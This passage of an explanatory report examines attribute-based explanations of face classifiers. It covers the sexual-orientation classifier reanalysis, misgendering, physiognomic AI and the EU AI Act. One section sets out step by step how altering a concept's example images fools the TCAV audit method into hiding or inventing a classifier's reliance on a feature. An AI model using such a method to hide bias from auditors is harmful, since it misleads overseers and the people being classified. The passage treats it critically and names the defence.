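So the reply works for an engineer who reads average effects and knows where the labels came from, but not for a member of the public, who would get an explanation about one person in everyday words.

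### The classifier said to read sexual orientation

Attribute explanations can also undermine a classifier's authority. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018), is the best-known example. It reanalysed a classifier that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski had developed using 35,326 pictures from a US dating website. Given one photograph of a gay person and one of a straight person, the classifier picked out the gay person 81 per cent of the time for men and 71 per cent for women, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Wang and Kosinski thought the main differences were in facial structure, such as jaw width and nose length, and suggested that hormones before birth had caused them.

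Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw other differences in the study's published average faces. The average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, unlike the average lesbian, and the average gay man visibly wore glasses. To test whether such differences were real, they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions. Straight women did wear eyeshadow more often than lesbians. Men attracted to men wore glasses more often than other men and more often liked how they looked in them, which suggests that the difference comes from taste rather than eyesight. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75 per cent more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache.

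They then tried to guess women's orientation from the answers alone. The simplest rule used one question. If just one of two women wore eyeshadow, guess that she was the straight one, and otherwise toss a coin. If a share a of straight women and a share b of lesbians wear eyeshadow, this rule is right with probability

0.5 + (a − b) / 2

It was right 63 per cent of the time, so the two shares must have differed by about 26 percentage points. Adding six questions, on makeup, lipstick, long hair, short hair, liking how one looks in glasses and working outdoors, raised the figure to 70 per cent. This was one point below the classifier, and the result varied by about three points depending on how the researchers split the data. Height, which does differ between the groups, gave only 51 per cent.

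Camera position, unlike makeup, can change how wide a jaw looks. A picture taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below and straight women from above, while gay men and lesbians tend to hold the camera level. The average faces are consistent with this, since the nostrils are darker on the straight man than on the gay man, and darker on the lesbian than on the straight woman. Wang and Kosinski had used a face-recognition network designed to be unaffected by such differences. But Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, found that a simple classifier using that network's output correctly identified which of 576 faces were turned to the right, with no errors.

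The reanalysis shows that 71 per cent is no evidence for facial structure until someone has ruled out styling. An older experiment with human judges is consistent with this. The judges recognised gay men 58 per cent of the time from pictures the men had posted on social media themselves, but only 52 per cent from pictures friends had posted. The reanalysis does not prove that the classifier used eyeshadow or camera angle. Nobody edited the photographs and ran the classifier again, the survey covered different people from those on the dating site, and there is no figure for men to compare with the 81 per cent. Two models can also reach the same accuracy using different information, as with lipstick and sex in the invented group of 1,000.

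Naming the attributes made it possible to ask people about them, and their answers undermined a claim about biology. A heat map could not have led to those questions, because a bright patch over the eyes does not distinguish eyeshadow from glasses.

Even when an attribute is correctly identified, it can be given the wrong cause. Both sides agreed that the average straight man had darker skin. Wang and Kosinski proposed testosterone as a cause, but the survey showed that men attracted only to women were 29 per cent more likely to work outdoors. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object to this line of research because it strips the context from a social phenomenon. A list of attributes with percentages has the same problem unless someone restores the context. A classifier that guesses from eyeshadow can also still expose someone,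 and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that their reanalysis does not remove the danger to privacy.

### Being told one's gender

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed 58 papers on software that recognises gender. About 95 per cent of them treated gender as binary, 72 per cent treated it as unchangeable, and 60 per cent treated it as a property of the body. CelebA's Male label fits all three assumptions.

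*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial face-analysis services on Instagram photographs whose owners had stated their gender in a hashtag. On average, the services correctly classified 98.3 per cent of people who used the tag for women and 97.6 per cent of those who used the tag for men, but only 87.3 per cent of trans women and 70.5 per cent of trans men. They misclassified everyone who identified as non-binary, agender or genderqueer, because the services had no labels for these genders.

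An explanation can make such an error worse. A trans man whom a classifier labels female may learn that the label was based on his high cheekbones and lack of a beard, which is in effect a list of the features that supposedly mark him as a woman. If Male is one of the explanatory attributes, the error can also reach people who never asked about gender. The same man might ask why a classifier called him "not young" and get an answer that treats him as a woman.

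Auditors who dropped gender altogether would miss some effects. De Mijolla and colleagues needed a label for perceived sex to find that it influenced predicted attractiveness. But that finding is about a whole dataset and does not require telling any individual what sex they are. An auditor comparing groups can ask people for their gender. Explanations of a single prediction are safer if they name the beard, the makeup and the hair separately, as Denton and colleagues preferred to do when they edited faces.

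### Reading character from faces

Physiognomy, the belief that a person's face reveals their character, goes back to antiquity. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call it a junk science that people in each age revive with the newest methods, from anthropology in the nineteenth century to artificial intelligence in the twenty-first. They give the example of two computer scientists in China who reported that their software could recognise "criminals" from an identity photograph with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) use that term for software that uses people's physical or behavioural characteristics to infer their character, abilities or future, or to rank them on these. They argue that legislators should ban such software.

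Mainstream researchers also infer personality from faces. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), the economists Guenzel, Kogan, Niessner and Shue used software to score 96,000 business-school graduates on five personality traits from their LinkedIn photographs. The scores helped predict the graduates' school rank, pay and later careers. The economists describe the method as suitable for wide use in research and hiring, but add that using it to screen job applicants raises ethical concerns about discrimination and autonomy.

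The scores predict pay, but this doesn't show that they measure personality. A good haircut, an expensive photographer or a face that employers happen to like could raise both the score and the salary, much as eyeshadow, rather than facial structure, could explain the dating site results. Employers who hired by the score would repeat whatever preferences had produced the salaries.

CelebA has no label for honesty or diligence, so inferring character from its attributes requires another classifier that rates character. Explaining a trustworthiness score by CelebA attributes would then produce a claim of the same form as those in old physiognomy manuals, such as "trustworthy, because of high cheekbones". The explanation could revive physiognomy or discredit it, depending on which attributes the researcher included. If the list included Smiling and the explanation attributed most of the score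 to it, readers would see that the software had rated an expression. The same score would appear to depend on the shape of the face if the list contained only noses, lips and cheekbones.

### False reassurance

An explanation can also harm people by failing to reveal a bias, since a report that finds nothing wrong may end the search. The simplest way for this to happen is that the attribute that matters is missing from the list or too coarse. Take 100 invented faces, of which 5 are pale, 85 have medium skin and 10 have dark skin. A classifier gives the pale and medium faces an average score of 0.60 and the dark ones 0.40. An auditor with only the label Pale Skin would compare 0.60 for the pale faces with

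(85 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.40) / 95 = 0.58

for all the others. The reported effect of skin colour would be 0.02, although dark-skinned people lose 0.20. The labelling contains no mistakes, and the arithmetic is correct.

Camera angle causes a similar problem because CelebA has no label for it. If a classifier responded to photos taken from below, an explanation limited to the forty attributes might name Big Nose or Double Chin as the cause, or miss the effect.

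A familiar label can also make people trust a model without good reason. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* shows a face on which the evidence for the lipstick score was strongest on the cheek for one bottleneck model, CEM, and in the background for another, ProtoCBM. Someone who saw only "lipstick: yes" beside a woman wearing lipstick would have no reason to doubt either model.

Deliberate manipulation is possible as well. Brown and Kvinge, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked TCAV without touching the classifier. Whoever can alter the example photographs behind a concept direction can alter the explanation. To hide the importance of stripes to a classifier of zebras, the attack works like this:

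1. Run 1,000 unrelated pictures through a network and average their activations.
2. Change each of the 40 example pictures of stripes slightly, so that its activations move towards that average. No colour value may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.
3. Hand over the altered pictures as the examples of "striped".

The direction that TCAV then finds no longer represents stripes, so stripes seem not to matter to the classifier. The altered pictures had the same effect when TCAV was applied to two networks of a different design from the one used to make them. Brown and Kvinge could also make an irrelevant concept look important by moving the examples towards another concept instead of an unrelated average. For example, they made pictures of corgis appear to matter for recognising honeycombs. Even random noise in the examples changed the scores, so the method can go wrong without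 an attacker.

These experiments used objects, textures and birds, but the method doesn't depend on the subject. A company that wanted to hide its classifier's reliance on sex could try the same with example photographs of men. An auditor can prevent this by collecting the examples independently, but that would not help against the cruder trick of leaving Male off the list of attributes.

### What European law covers

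The European Union's AI Act regulates some uses of these classifiers as biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories on the basis of their biometric data. Facial images count as biometric data even if nobody could identify the person from them. The Act's preamble lists sex, age, hair colour and personality traits among the possible categories. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) add that sorting people by facial features or skin colour can count as biometric categorisation, but sorting them by clothes or accessories, such as hats and scarves, does not.

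Being biometric categorisation does not by itself make a system illegal or even "high-risk", the Act's term for systems with strict duties. That depends on what the system infers:

| What the system infers from a face | Biometric categorisation? | Treatment under the biometric rules |
|---|---|---|
| Race, sexual orientation, sex life, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership | Yes | Banned |
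| Ethnic origin, health | Yes | High-risk |
| Age, gender, hair colour | Yes | Neither |
| Attractiveness | Yes, by the definition | Neither |
| Hats, scarves and other accessories | No | Not covered |

Under the draft, age and gender are not high-risk because data-protection law does not list them among its specially protected characteristics. Hair colour and attractiveness are not on that list either, so the same reasoning should apply to them, although the draft does not mention attractiveness. Two other CelebA labels are less clear. A score for Pale Skin would fall under the ban if the system used it to infer race, and a score for Chubby might be high-risk if the system used it to infer something about health. Smiling is subject to a separate rule on emotion recognition. According to the European Commission, inferring from a smile that somebody is happy counts as emotion recognition,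 but detecting the smile does not.

A classifier can also be high-risk because of its purpose. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk area, so a firm that chose applicants by their predicted attractiveness or personality would come under the strict duties whichever trait it scored. Similarly, according to the draft, software that estimates age and gender at a border can become high-risk if officials use the results to assess the danger travellers pose.

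Only part of this is in force in December 2026. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, so selling or using a system that infers individuals' sexual orientation from their faces is illegal in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system has had to tell the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission. The duties for high-risk biometric systems were due to start the same day, but the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The draft guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expected the final version by the end of 2026.

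The duty now in force requires disclosing that a system is sorting people, but not the reasons for its answers. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. A firm could try to satisfy that right with a list of appearance labels, which would bring back every problem described above. Most of the classifiers in the CelebA literature are exempt from these rules because the Act excludes systems built solely for scientific research.

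### Disclosure and alternatives

Researchers have begun to state in their papers what the labels are. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* has one of the fuller disclosures. Besides warning about annotators' judgements and the dataset's biases, it limits the labels' use to testing whether a model finds the right part of the face. It also states that the researchers collected no new face images and identified nobody.

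This disclosure is in an appendix, so people who see only the finished explanation will miss it. The experiment also only partly follows it. The researchers removed Attractive and Male from the explanatory attributes but kept both in the definition of the target, so every prediction still includes a judgment of whether someone is attractive. The disclosure describes the labels as subjective but gives no error rates, so readers don't learn that Eyeglasses is nearly always right and Oval Face is little better than a guess.

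Researchers could test explanation methods without using faces. The same model also ran on birds, household objects, animals and historic buildings. Its lead over the best competitor in locating attributes ranged from 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points and was smallest on CelebA, so faces contributed least to the case for the method. One of the bird datasets is computer-generated, and the software that drew the birds records exactly which beak and tail each one has. Researchers can therefore check explanations more reliably on that dataset, without labeling people "chubby". Leaving faces out doesn't help anyone who has to audit a face classifier already in use, however.

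Such audits can now use photographs of people who agreed to take part. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang et al., 2025) presents 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants can withdraw their consent, and they supplied details such as their age, pronouns and ancestry themselves. Annotators therefore don't have to guess at labels like Male and Young, and the objection that nobody asked the celebrities in CelebA doesn't apply. The collection is about a twentieth of CelebA's size, which is enough to test a classifier but rather small for training one. Self-reporting also wouldn't fix the Attractive label, since asking people whether they are attractive would only replace the annotators' opinion with another.

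The easiest change is to the wording. "She is less attractive because of her big nose" could become "the score for the label Attractive fell by 0.08 when an editor changed the picture towards the label Big Nose". The second version makes clear that these are labels, and it includes the size of the effect and how it was measured. It also avoids the second premise of the argument from authority, because it does not assert that the woman has a big nose. However, people shorten such sentences when they repeat them, which brings back the harmful wording. It would be easy to test whether the longer version changes what readers believe by showing each version to a different group, with the same photograph and prediction, and asking whether the prediction was fair.
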